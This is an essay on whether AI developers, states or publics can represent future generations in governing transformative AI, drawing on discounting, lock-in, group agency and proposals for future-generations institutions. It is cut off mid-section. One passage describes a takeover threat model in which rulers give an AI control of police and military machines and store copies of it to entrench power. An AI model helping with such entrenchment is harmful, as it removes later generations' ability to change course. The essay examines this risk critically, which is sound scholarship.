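# Which actors can represent long-term interests in the governance of transformative AI

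## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governing it means deciding who may build such systems, when to release them, what they may do and who keeps control of them. The people who make these decisions work in companies and governments and often have only months or a few years to decide. The effects may last for centuries, long after those people have died. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) puts the start of the "far future" at roughly a hundred years after a decision and describes several ways in which AI could still matter by then, from the elimination of disease to a totalitarian regime that uses AI to stay in power.

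In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that people have had limited power to settle the future in advance because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their death. He argues that advanced AI could remove all of these limits. If so, people with thirty or forty years left to live may make decisions that later generations cannot easily undo, and it matters a good deal whether anyone involved can act for those generations.

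### Who might act for the long term, and how to tell

The candidates fall into three groups: developers, states and publics.

Developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Some claim a purpose extending well beyond their investors' lifetimes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has already planned who will control it after its founders leave, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (October 2026).

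States include legislatures, courts and agencies as well as the government of the day. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) gives governments the primary role in safeguarding future generations, which it defines as all generations that do not yet exist. But in practice, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo) argues, AI policy too often follows more immediate concerns such as economic competition or intellectual property.

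Publics are the people who live under the decisions. They take part as voters and customers, and sometimes as members of a citizens' panel. A public outlasts its members because new people are born as others die, but it has no office and cannot sign agreements.

Representing others means speaking or acting for them in a decision, with some basis for claiming to do so. Three tests help to judge whether a developer, a state or a public can represent long-term interests.

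The test of interest is whether the actor has an interest in what happens after its present members die. A member's affection for their grandchildren is not enough, because that interest belongs to the member and leaves with them. The actor has a durable stake if the interest would remain after everyone in the organisation had been replaced, one by one.

The test of voice is whether anyone can state that interest with authority. A member of parliament has authority because voters chose that person and can choose someone else next time. People born in 2150 can do neither. The United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* acknowledges that they are also not alive to tell anyone what they need or think, and that there is a great deal about them nobody can presume to know. The policy brief instead makes the modest claim that the living should preserve future people's ability to determine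 their own needs. A spokesperson relying on that claim could say rather little about tax policy, for example, but more about choices that later generations could not reverse.

The test of endurance is whether the interest survives turnover, financial pressure and political pressure. For example, a founder who sincerely cares about the year 2200, and can clearly explain why, may still sell the company to someone who does not care about it.

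### Survival of an institution and interests of future people

An institution that aims to survive has a reason to plan ahead, which can look from outside like concern for future people. The two often go together, since an institution must survive to keep its promises. But an institution can also plan for its own survival with no concern for future people at all.

MacAskill offers an extreme case in which Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI that closely imitated his personality. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. It would have a strong interest in the year 2300, because its rulers would expect to be alive then. It would also have a spokesman of undisputed authority, and no election, bribe or death of a leader would change its course. The regime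 would therefore do very well on interest, voice and endurance, but the interest it represented would be its rulers' own, and its subjects' descendants would suffer as a result.

Asking the descendants might not expose the problem either. MacAskill expects that a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology could design the next generation, human or artificial, to approve of the regime. Their consent would then be weak evidence, because the ruler had designed them to give it.

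An actor's survival can also conflict with the interests of future people. A developer that came to believe its own systems were too dangerous might serve future people best by closing down, and a government might serve them best by giving up a power it could have kept. An actor that puts its own survival first will find either very hard. The three tests therefore apply to an actor's interest in how later people fare, and its determination to survive counts in its favour only as far as it helps them.

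### Discount rates

A discount rate is the yearly percentage rate at which a decision-maker reduces the value of future benefits. The reduction compounds, so at a rate *r*, the value of a benefit that arrives in *t* years is divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. In a table from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, $1 million received in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1%, about $52,000 at 3%, and a little over $1,000 at 7%.

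A high rate can look like proof of short-termism, which means giving later consequences less weight than one's own aims or duties call for. It is not proof, because the rate bundles together several reasons for counting later benefits less. The British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, the Green Book, shows the parts. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, set out the formula behind the rate of 3.5% then in force:

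*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*

- δ, at 0.5%, is pure time preference. It marks down later wellbeing simply because it comes later.
- μ*g*, at 2%, reflects an expectation that people will be richer, so that an extra pound will do them less good. Here *g* is the growth of consumption per person and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.
- *L*, at 1%, is an allowance for catastrophe.

Only δ expresses a lower regard for future people as such. Applied alone for a century, it would leave a benefit with about three fifths of its value, far more than a twentieth. Whether δ should be above zero is a moral question. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points out that economics alone cannot determine the discount rate, because the choice depends on how much one values future generations. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached different answers about climate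 change partly for this reason. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* explains that Stern counts all generations as equally worthy of concern, while Nordhaus takes the present generation's point of view.

Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. The Treasury has since announced a cut from 3.5% to 3%, the news site WDEZ reported. On Freeman and Groom's schedule, a benefit 100 years away counts for about a thirteenth of its value. They proposed much lower rates for projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness. At those rates, the same benefit would keep about a third of its value. Beyond 125 years, they would drop standard rates and have officials analyse the effects on welfare directly.

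They also doubted that discounting suits irreversible outcomes, such as extinction and lock-in. For these they preferred "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. They were writing about public spending in general, but the advice fits transformative AI rather well, since some of the most important decisions about it close off other decisions.

Recent changes to the US discount rate show how the test of endurance applies to a number in official guidance. Circular A-4 tells US federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a version that lowered the central discount rate from 3% to 2%. Resources for the Future's *Circular A-4* attributes the change to falling market interest rates and advances in research. The lower rate raised the weight of a benefit to people a century from now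 from about a twentieth of the weight of the same benefit today to about a seventh. Agencies began applying the new version to proposed rules in March 2024. The new version lasted about fifteen months. In February 2025, a few weeks after a new president took office, OMB rescinded it and restored the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the yearly chance that an institution or commitment ends. It compounds over time, much as a discount rate does. At a steady hazard rate of 3%, about one in twenty institutions will still exist after a century, and at 1% a little more than one in three will.

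Discount rates and hazard rates are easy to confuse because they resemble each other, and the Green Book has combined them. Its 1% allowance for catastrophe covers existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, without specifying how much each contributes. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but justify it as an adjustment for the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when society is already doing well. Separating the two rates helps in judging developers and states. A discount rate expresses how much someone chooses to care about a later date. A hazard rate describes how likely a promise is to lapse before then, and better institutional design may lower it. A company could sincerely apply a discount rate of zero and still offer the people of 2126 very little if its commitments tend to lapse after fifteen years.

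### Person-affecting and impersonal views

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate mostly means people alive now. On an impersonal view, good lives count equally no matter who lives them or when. Suppose humanity dies out painlessly in 2200. Someone who holds a person-affecting view and considers only people alive now will see little loss, since those people will already be dead. Someone who holds an impersonal view will also count as a loss every good life that would have followed.

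Person-affecting and impersonal views differ over whether it is a loss if later generations never exist. The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus is related but separate, because both assume that later generations will exist and disagree about how much weight to give them.

### Lock-in

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or rulers, becomes very hard to change. MacAskill borrows a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition has no sharp boundary and does not require society to stand still.

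In the mechanism that MacAskill takes from the same three researchers, a dominant power trains an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, and gives it control of the machines that do the work of police and soldiers. The power stores copies of the system in several places so that no single accident can destroy it, and periodically reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted from their purpose. The rulers can do this in stages. If they can secure ten years in power, they can use those years to secure twenty more, and those twenty to secure forty.

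Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in is among the weakest parts of the case, and that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". History also gives some reason to doubt that lock-in is likely. Clarke and Whittlestone recall that Japan under the Tokugawa largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated social order for more than 200 years, until the threat of Western colonisation forced it to rearm. MacAskill answers that a single global power would face no such outside threat, and that an unsettled past is weak evidence about the future in any case, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stops in one slot.

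That answer makes permanent lock-in conceivable, and it depends heavily on the absence of rivals. But representation would be a problem even if lock-in were not permanent, because an arrangement that lasted only as long as the Tokugawa order would still bind several generations who had no part in making it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophers can work out whether a group can have interests and whether future people have claims on people alive today, but they cannot tell by argument alone whether a particular board or ministry will honour such claims.

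Economists and others who build formal models choose assumptions, such as a discount rate and a chance of catastrophe, and derive who gains from moving quickly and who gains from waiting. These models help identify which assumption a disagreement depends on, but they are a poor way to get a single answer because small errors in the assumptions compound over long periods. For example, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% multiplies the weight of a benefit a century away by about seven.

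In an experiment, researchers can change one rule and see whether people leave more for those who come after them, which gives better evidence about causes than any historical record. But the stakes are small, and the "next generation" is usually other volunteers who arrive within hours or days. Surveys reach far more people and can measure how much they say they value the distant future, but not what they would give up for it. Surveys also cannot include anyone unborn.

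Data on how long firms, states and other bodies last can be used to estimate hazard rates, which are a direct measure of endurance. However, an institution's age does not show whom it served or whether it kept its original purpose, which it may have abandoned long ago. If MacAskill is right that AI could help rulers stay in power, past hazard rates may also overestimate future ones.

The most relevant evidence is the record of public bodies and companies that claim to act for the long term, because some of them have had to choose between acting on that claim and gaining money or political favour. There are few such cases, and they differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which feature caused a particular body to survive or fail. Most of the public bodies also worked on matters other than AI, and none of the leading AI developers is old enough to have outlived the generation that founded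 it.

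## Can a group have interests that outlive its members?

Whether an AI developer could keep an interest in the distant future after its founders are gone depends partly on philosophical questions about what interests are and who can have them. The same is true of states and publics. The simplest case to start with is a person who cares about something that will happen after their own death.

### Interests that survive a person's death

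In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that a person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Everyone has some interests, such as health. Others come from a person's own long-range goals, such as raising a family or advancing a cause. Wanting something badly is not enough to create an interest. Few football fans, for example, have an interest in their team's victory unless they have bet on it. The want must be stable and deep-rooted, and the person must be able to reasonably hope for the result and do something to bring it about. By this standard, a researcher who has devoted a career to making AI turn out well for the world of 2200 has an interest in that outcome, while many people who hope for it do not.

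Some interests end when the person who holds them dies. Someone who wants to write a great book, for example, must be alive to write it. But a person's interests in a good reputation, the welfare of their children and the success of a political cause can all be secured or ruined after their death. Feinberg distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which happens when the wanted thing comes about, from satisfaction, which is the pleasure of believing that it has. Because fulfilment does not require anyone to feel anything, a person's wants can be fulfilled after they die, even though they can no longer feel satisfaction.

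Feinberg tests the idea on a man who spends thirty years building an institution to serve his ideals. In one version, the institution collapses a month before the man dies, and his friends hide the news, so he dies contented. Most people would agree that the collapse harmed him. In another, the institution begins to fail a month after his death and is gone within a year. Feinberg sees no relevant difference between the two, since the man learns nothing in either case. In the last, people break the solemn promises they made to the man once he is dead and destroy the institution by spreading lies about it.

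The philosopher Ernest Partridge rejected the idea that people's interests survive their death. As *The interests of the dead* summarises his argument, an interest needs someone to have it, and after death there is no such person. Feinberg answers that posthumous harm is harm to the person who once lived, much as creditors can charge a dead man's debts to his estate. Philosophers still disagree about whether such harm is possible. Kultgen argues against the idea but lists Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit among those who have endorsed it.

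Who is right matters little for AI governance. Partridge can accept that the founder cared, while alive, about what would become of his institution, and this concern shapes how a founder builds. On either view, the interest is the founder's own. It does not give the institution a lasting stake, and after his death only other people can look after it.

### Scheffler's doomsday scenario

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that nearly everyone depends on what happens after they die. By "afterlife" he means that other people will go on living. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death.

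Few people would be indifferent to learning that everyone else would die soon after them, and Scheffler thinks many would also lose interest in what they are doing now. For example, cancer researchers willingly work towards a cure that may be decades away, knowing that they may die before it is found. But most of a cure's value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time, so in this scenario many researchers would see little point in carrying on.

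Grief for family and friends might explain that reaction, so Scheffler turns to a P. D. James novel in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. No one dies early in this scenario, but he still expects widespread apathy and despair. He points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, whereas an end to births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in this respect, the birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

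One objection is that the people in the novel are reacting to a shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. People may instead be troubled by a bad ending to human history, in which case a good ending might trouble them less. He admits that all these reactions are conjecture. The cancer researchers are better evidence, because people do work for results they will not live to see.

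So a person's concerns need not stop at death, but the argument leaves open how far into the future they extend. Someone could find the asteroid unbearable and hardly care whether humanity lasts another 500 years or another 5,000. The argument is also more about whether there will be people than about how well they will live, so it applies less clearly to a permanent dictatorship, under which many people would still exist. Still, it gives even someone with a person-affecting view a reason to care about extinction, because the prospect would damage the lives of people alive now.

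Scheffler adds that people want what they value to last, and use groups to preserve it because groups can live much longer than individuals. He defines a tradition as a practice whose organising purpose is to preserve something of value beyond any one generation. Its participants can think of themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors. This is an attractive account of how concern for the future gets passed on, but it also describes a motive for lock-in, because custodians want their successors to share their values, and the successors might have preferred others.

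### How a group can hold a position of its own

A tradition can outlast its followers, but it cannot decide whether to release an AI system. A group has to be an agent to make that decision. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their individual members. An agent in this sense has beliefs and aims, and acts on them fairly consistently.

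A group first needs a decision procedure, and majority voting is not always adequate. Suppose a company's three directors agree to delay a new AI system if the risk to later generations is serious and waiting would reduce it.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would waiting reduce it? | Should the company wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
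| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts both reasons for waiting and votes against waiting. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. They proved that when questions are linked in this way, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

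The board can avoid the problem by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows from those votes. It would then wait, even though two of its three directors would individually choose not to. This is the main reason for saying that a group can hold a position of its own. The position still depends on what the directors think, but nobody can work it out by counting how many of them share it.

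Consistency over time works the same way. Suppose the board settles the first question in January and the second in March, then votes on waiting in June. If it votes without regard to its earlier decisions, it may contradict them. To have a stable aim, the directors must keep a record of those decisions and either follow them or openly revise them.

By June the directors may also be different people. If the new directors use the same procedure and treat the earlier decisions as the company's own, the company has kept one position even though all its directors have changed. A group could have a lasting stake in this way. List has since built on this account in work on group responsibility, which matters for AI because the people who made a decision may have left long before its effects appear.

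This account is incomplete, however, because someone has to notice that June's vote conflicts with January's and care enough to say so. Only the directors and the people around them can do that.

### Hobbes on succession and Burke on partnership

States faced the problem of changing membership long before companies did. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observes that monarchs and whole assemblies die, and argues that without some arrangement for replacing them, people would fall back into war each time. He calls this arrangement, the right of succession, an "artificial eternity".

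How succession works depends on who rules. A monarch names an heir. If he has not, succession follows custom or, where there is none, the presumption that he would prefer his own child. A ruling assembly of a few fills its own vacancies, as some boards and trusts do today. If a king holds power only for life and nobody has the right to choose the next one, the commonwealth ends when he dies.

Succession ensures that somebody always holds the office and has authority to act, but the successor may not want what the predecessor wanted. Hobbes also thought that office-holders mostly put their private interest first when it conflicts with the public one. He thought monarchy eased this problem, because a king cannot be rich if his subjects are poor. That gives a king a good reason to care about his subjects' prosperity during his reign. His reason to care about it a century later is weaker and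 depends on what he feels for his heirs.

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) argues that shared aims, and not only succession, connect the generations of a state. Traders in "pepper and coffee" may dissolve their partnership when they like, he writes, but a state is a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn, because its ends, such as science, art and virtue, take many generations to achieve. This argument depends on the length of the task, so it applies to anything that takes longer than a lifetime, which could include developing transformative AI safely.

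But partnerships normally rest on consent, which the dead and the unborn cannot give. Burke appeals instead to a divine order that binds people whether they agree or not, which will not persuade readers who do not share his religion. Thomas Jefferson, by contrast, held that one generation has no right to bind the next. Burke's defence of inherited property, including the Church's, against France's National Assembly also illustrates a difficulty with the idea. Anyone who speaks for the whole partnership will find it much easier to speak for the dead than for the unborn, because the dead leave deeds, laws and buildings from which the living can work out what they wanted.

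### Companies, states and publics

A company meets the conditions for group agency fairly easily, since it has a charter, a board that votes, and minutes of the board's decisions. But its owners can usually change its aims by amending the charter, replacing the directors or selling the business, unless the founders have put control somewhere else, such as in a purpose trust, which exists to serve an aim and has no owners. If all the shareholders of an AI developer sold, one by one, to people who bought for the profits, the company could keep its name, board and procedures but lose its interest in what happens in the year 2200.

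A state has succession in Hobbes's sense, and a new government inherits the treaties and debts of the old one. But in a democracy, the government's aims are supposed to change when voters want them to. The US Office of Management and Budget, for example, remained the same office when it reversed its own decision on the discount rate under a new president. A state's positions are more durable when a single election cannot easily change them, as with those in a constitution. This durability should have limits, because a state that no election could redirect would be well placed to keep its promises to later generations but could just as easily persist in its mistakes.

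A public is different from both, because it is not an agent until somebody organises it. Hobbes argues in *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, that a multitude becomes one person only when a single representative, either one man or an assembly, acts for it with the consent of each member. The unity lies in the representative, and the multitude remains many people with many views. A poll in which seven in ten people said they cared about future generations would record many separate attitudes. Nobody would yet have reconciled those attitudes with the wish for lower taxes, or have authority to bargain based on them.

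A public can acquire a position in several ways, and each has a drawback:

- A vote settles one question, after which the voters go home. Nobody is responsible for making it fit the next vote, and voters can easily approve a programme and reject the tax that pays for it.
- An assembly can work through linked questions together. But a citizens' panel that disbands after delivering its report has a decision procedure and no continuity.
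- A spokesman can be consistent for years, though the views may come to be the spokesman's own.

An assembly can also fail to decide. Hobbes warns that an assembly with an even number of members may deadlock, and that one where every member has a veto often becomes "mute" when it matters most. A world assembly on AI that gave each country a veto would have this problem.

The public is the actor most likely to last. Hobbes notes that a democracy needs no right of succession, because an assembly of everyone cannot die out unless the people do. But the public has difficulty forming a position.

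Hobbes also considers those who cannot authorise anyone, such as young children. A guardian can act for a child, but the guardian's authority comes from whoever governs the child, and the child may later judge what the guardian did. Hobbes does not apply this to the unborn. If we did, the present state would appoint their guardian and could remove that guardian, and the people the guardian served could judge the guardian's actions only when it was too late to matter.

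### Are group interests only the interests of individuals?

A sceptic might accept these points about procedures and still say that a group's interests are just those of its members. Lovett and Riedener test a version of this view in *Group agents and moral status*, according to which we really owe anything we seem to owe an organisation to one or more of its members.

Lovett and Riedener conclude that the simple sceptical view, on which anything we owe a group is really owed to individual members, fails. Suppose an orphanage gave you a happy childhood, and every employee from that time has since left. If the orphanage now needs money, you seem to have some reason to help it. On the sceptic's view, you owe only the former staff, and perhaps not even them, since they may only have been doing their jobs. Similarly, if you break a contract with the University of Oxford, compensating individual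 dons would not put things right, because you would still need to compensate the university.

They propose that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful group action. To respect that interest, people must keep promises to organisations and show them gratitude as if the organisations had claims, though all the claims belong to individuals. They do not conclude that organisations matter in their own right. If being a rational agent were enough for full moral status, Goldman Sachs would have a claim to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil would have violated something like a right to life.

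This view of groups is more modest than the one the orphanage example first suggests, but it does little harm to the idea of a durable stake. Whether a group can hold an aim is a separate question from whether it matters for its own sake, and Lovett and Riedener take for granted that organisations have beliefs and intentions. Feinberg says people have a stake in their ultimate goals because they desire to achieve them. If a group can hold a goal steadily, it has something that works in much the same way. To act for later generations, a developer or a ministry needs a stable aim concerning their welfare but does not need any welfare of its own.

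The modest view, that a group's claims are really those of individuals, even has an advantage. If a developer had its own right to life, it could use that right as an excuse to carry on when it ought to close. On the modest view, its managers have to show that closing would wrong somebody.

### Is a purpose on paper enough?

A more practical worry is that a purpose in a charter has no effect unless people care about it. Scheffler describes valuing something as a mixture of believing it valuable, being open to certain emotions about it, and treating it as a reason to act, none of which a document can do. Directors who inherit a rule to wait when the risk is serious can decide that no risk is serious, or leave the matter off the agenda, without breaking any procedure.

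The written purpose still has some effect. It influences who applies for jobs, and unhappy employees can quote it in meetings. If the law allows someone to sue over it, a judge may enforce it against directors who do not care about it. But in every case the text depends on people to act on it, so the worry is largely correct. A written purpose can strengthen concern that someone already has, but it cannot replace that concern.

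The better hope is that new members come to share the concern. Feinberg discusses a similar case in which parents who value good character try to give their child new wants, so that the child's own happiness depends partly on being good. An organisation can do this with recruits by tying their pay, status and friendships to its purpose. If it succeeds, each generation of staff acquires the interest for itself, and the interest no longer depends on the founders.

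Passing a group's purpose on to new members is slow, and it is open to error because recruits learn the purpose from the people who hired them and may never have met the founders. Small changes at each handover can add up, so after four or five handovers the members may sincerely care about a purpose that the founders would not recognise.

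## Arguments for and against representing people not yet born

An organisation that keeps its aims as its members change could, in principle, stay committed to looking after people who will be born in 2150. Whether anyone should hold an official post speaking for those people is a separate question. Philosophers and political scientists have debated such posts mostly in relation to climate change and public debt, but most of their arguments apply to any decision that later generations would struggle to undo, including some decisions about transformative AI.

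### The case for a representative

Perhaps the simplest argument is that people who must live with a decision should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Zwarthoed's *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018) quotes a broad version by Robert Goodin, which covers everyone whose interests any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. The argument then goes:

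1. People whose interests a decision will probably affect have a right to take part in making it.
2. Some of today's decisions will probably affect people not yet born.
3. Those people cannot take part, but somebody could take part for them.
4. So somebody should.

Much of the principle's appeal is that it helps to explain why denying women the vote was wrong. Its weak point is the word "affect". Ludvig Beckman, whom Zwarthoed discusses, suggests that a decision affects people only if it fixes their legal rights and duties. On that reading, today's laws do not affect people in 2150, who will be free to repeal them. This reasoning is fair for a tax code, but it fails for any decision that takes away the power to repeal, which is the worry about lock-in.

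Another argument starts from children:

1. Young children have interests but cannot defend them or appoint anyone to do so.
2. We respond by giving children guardians, and it would be wrong to ignore their interests instead.
3. People not yet born will have interests too, and are even less able to defend them.
4. So they should have guardians as well.

Feinberg supports the third step, holding that people in the far future will have interests simply because they will be human, even though we cannot say who they will be. The analogy is weaker on what makes guardians do their job. A child's guardian usually knows and loves the child, a court can step in, and the child will one day be old enough to complain. A guardian for the people of 2150 would have none of these motives or checks.

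The remaining argument is about results:

1. The living owe later generations a fair share of resources and working institutions.
2. Elected governments regularly deliver less than this.
3. A representative would reduce the shortfall at an acceptable cost.
4. So later generations should have one.

Zwarthoed points out that this argument is no stronger than its third step. A committee with no votes would be enough if it protected later generations equally well, and there would be no reason to have a representative if none made any difference. The all-affected principle is more demanding because it gives later people a claim to a share of power whether or not it would benefit them.

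### Why elected governments neglect the future

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, sort the causes of short-termism by what decision-makers know, what they want, and what their institutions allow.

Ignorance of the future makes some discounting rational, since a benefit fifty years away is less certain than one next year. Other discounting is a mistake. People respond more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, and they tend to reuse whatever worked recently. John and MacAskill suggest that when the new coronavirus appeared, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have made a forecast from its own rate of spread and fatality rate. (Relying on the recent past is not always foolish, though. In the 1970s, people who trusted farmers to keep feeding a growing population did better than those who forecast mass famine.)

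Like most people, decision-makers tend to be impatient and to favour their friends, family and community, none of whom will be alive in 2150. Institutions add to this short-term focus. Politicians look two to five years ahead because they want to win the next election, and official cost estimates often stop after a few years. Governments also have no strong way to commit their successors, so voters who expect the next government to break a long-term promise have little reason to pay taxes for it now.

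The political philosopher Dennis Thompson adds a more respectable cause of democracy's bias towards the present. Supporters of democracy, including John Stuart Mill, have long held that people are the best judges of their own interests, so representatives listen to people who can state their interests. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, also sees a virtue in this bias. A democracy is less likely than other forms of government to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal, because that generation can vote against it. Any reform that weakens the bias gives up some of this protection.

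### Four proposals and the problem of capture

John and MacAskill propose four reforms, beginning with research institutes inside government that would report regularly to the public on long-term trends and the expected effects of policy. The institutes would choose their own subjects, and professional associations, not politicians, might choose the researchers. Parliament might have to read and respond to the reports.

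They would also require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The bill's sponsors would have to research those effects and publish their findings. A "soft" version would rely on embarrassment. A "hard" version could make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage, reduced by any expected benefits. The statements would use a pure time preference of zero and have no cut-off date.

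Futures assemblies would be permanent panels of 50 to 250 citizens, drawn by lot, who advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They could summon experts and set their own agenda. Their advice would not be binding, but John and MacAskill expect that a government would damage its reputation by ignoring it.

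John and MacAskill's most radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Bills would need the approval of both houses. Most members would be chosen by lottery from among voters, and some perhaps by lottery from among experts. The house would pursue published long-term targets, and its members' pensions would depend on how things had turned out decades later. John and MacAskill call this speculative and prefer to start with weaker bodies, partly because new governments are less likely to abolish them.

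Jess Riedel objected that the proposals neglect public choice, the study of how officials and interest groups pursue their own ends inside government. Groups with short-term interests would try to capture the research institutes. Members of an assembly would be instructed to serve future people, but nobody would check whether they did or reward them for it. Opponents of a project could also use impact statements to delay it for unrelated reasons, as they already do with environmental impact statements. An environmental forecast can at least be proved wrong within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast about 2150 within its writer's lifetime.

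Tyler John replied that lotteries and frequent changes of leadership would make capture harder. He also said that the assembly was meant to free people from the elections, parties and fundraising that interfere with their concern for the future, not to create that concern, which most people already have to some degree. He found the point about impact statements hardest to answer, and suggested that an independent body could write them.

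These replies work better for elections and donors than for experts. If an association of AI engineers chose the researchers for an institute on AI, it might sincerely choose the best people in the field, but most of them would have careers that depend on AI development continuing. Riedel's objection makes the third step of the argument from results much less certain, though it does not show that such bodies would be useless.

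### Nobody can appoint or dismiss the representative

Any public body can be captured, but representatives of the unborn face a further difficulty because the people they serve can never remove them. *Enfranchising the future*, by Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, takes from Hanna Pitkin the traditional account of representation, in which a representative's acts count as the acts of the people represented. Americans can say that they passed a law through Congress because they elected its members and can vote them out. People born in 2150 could not say the same about a representative serving today.

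One reply is to select representatives carefully. Zwarthoed borrows Jane Mansbridge's distinction between controlling representatives with the threat of dismissal and selecting people who already want the right thing. We rely largely on selection for judges and nannies. But parents can also dismiss a nanny, and they care a great deal about the child. A guardian for the people of 2150 would be selected by people alive today, whose lack of concern for future people was the original problem.

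Jensen poses a dilemma about representing future people, which Zwarthoed also discusses. If the living do not care enough about future people, they will choose poor representatives, and if they do care enough, they don't need representatives. This leaves out the many people who care somewhat but forget under pressure. They could use an official whose job is to raise the subject, much as a person who means to save may set up a standing order. Zwarthoed adds that having to justify a policy to someone who speaks for later generations may gradually change what legislators care about.

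Tyler John offers a more ingenious reply in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. Citizens chosen by lot would sit in a futures assembly, and about 30 years later another assembly would set their pension bonus according to how well they had served the future. This alone would extend their horizon by only 30 years. But the later assembly's bonus would depend on the judgement of the one after it, so its members would have a reason to judge as their successors would want. The first assembly would therefore have to look about 60 years ahead, then 90, and so on.

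If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, its members have nothing to gain by judging honestly. Earlier assemblies still have a reason to judge honestly if they are confident that the last one will do so anyway. If they doubt it, the second-to-last assembly has no such reason, so neither does the one before it, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which assembly will be the last, the incentive can survive as long as each assembly thinks the scheme is likely enough to continue. The economist Charlotte Siegmann proved this.

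The proof also allows bad outcomes. Each assembly rewards whatever it expects the next to reward, so a corrupt series of assemblies could settle on paying everybody the full bonus. The scheme might also end before it pays anyone: with a 3% chance of ending each year, it would have only about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 74%. The scheme therefore answers the objection about dismissal only in a country whose institutions are already durable.

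### People who do not exist yet, and might never exist

Some philosophers doubt that there is anyone to represent. They argue that people who do not exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report the usual reply that future people will have rights when they exist, and that those rights limit what we may do now. If a company buries barrels of poison that will leak in 150 years, the people who fall ill will have a right not to be poisoned. It seems odd to excuse the company because its victims were born after it buried the barrels.

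Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is a harder objection to dismiss. Suppose a government must choose between using up a resource and conserving it. The choice changes prices, jobs and where people live, and therefore who meets whom and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After a century or two, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the government uses up the resource, people will be poorer, but conserving it would not have made them better off, because they would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy seems to have harmed nobody.

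Someone who represents people not yet born may also influence which people are born. For example, an official might have to vote on whether to release a transformative AI system now or wait ten years. The release would change nearly everyone's working life, so different people would be born depending on the vote. Whichever way the official votes, those people would owe their existence partly to that vote and have no obvious ground to complain about it.

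A utilitarian can answer that it doesn't matter who the people are, only how well their lives go. This impersonal view deals with the problem directly, but Thompson sees two drawbacks. First, it may motivate people less, because most find "you will make someone worse off" a more persuasive reason than "the total will be lower". Second, if the aim is the greatest total wellbeing, a government should keep enlarging the population even when this makes everyone's life much worse.

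It may be enough for a representative to act for whoever comes to exist. A school's trustees act for its pupils in 2050 without knowing who they will be. They would be failing at their job if they let the roof fall in, even if a better roof would have attracted entirely different families. On this view, the non-identity problem shows that "harm" is often the wrong word for what we do to distant generations, but we still have a duty to hand things on in good condition. This argument will not persuade someone with a strict person-affecting view, who will want one based on the interests of people alive now.

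### Their wishes are unknown

A guardian for future people in 1860s Britain would probably have tried to save coal, since the economist W. S. Jevons had just warned that it would run short, but we might have preferred less smoke. Thompson accepts that not knowing what later people will want rules out trying to serve the full range of their wants. We cannot be sure, for example, that they will want national parks or need renewable fuels.

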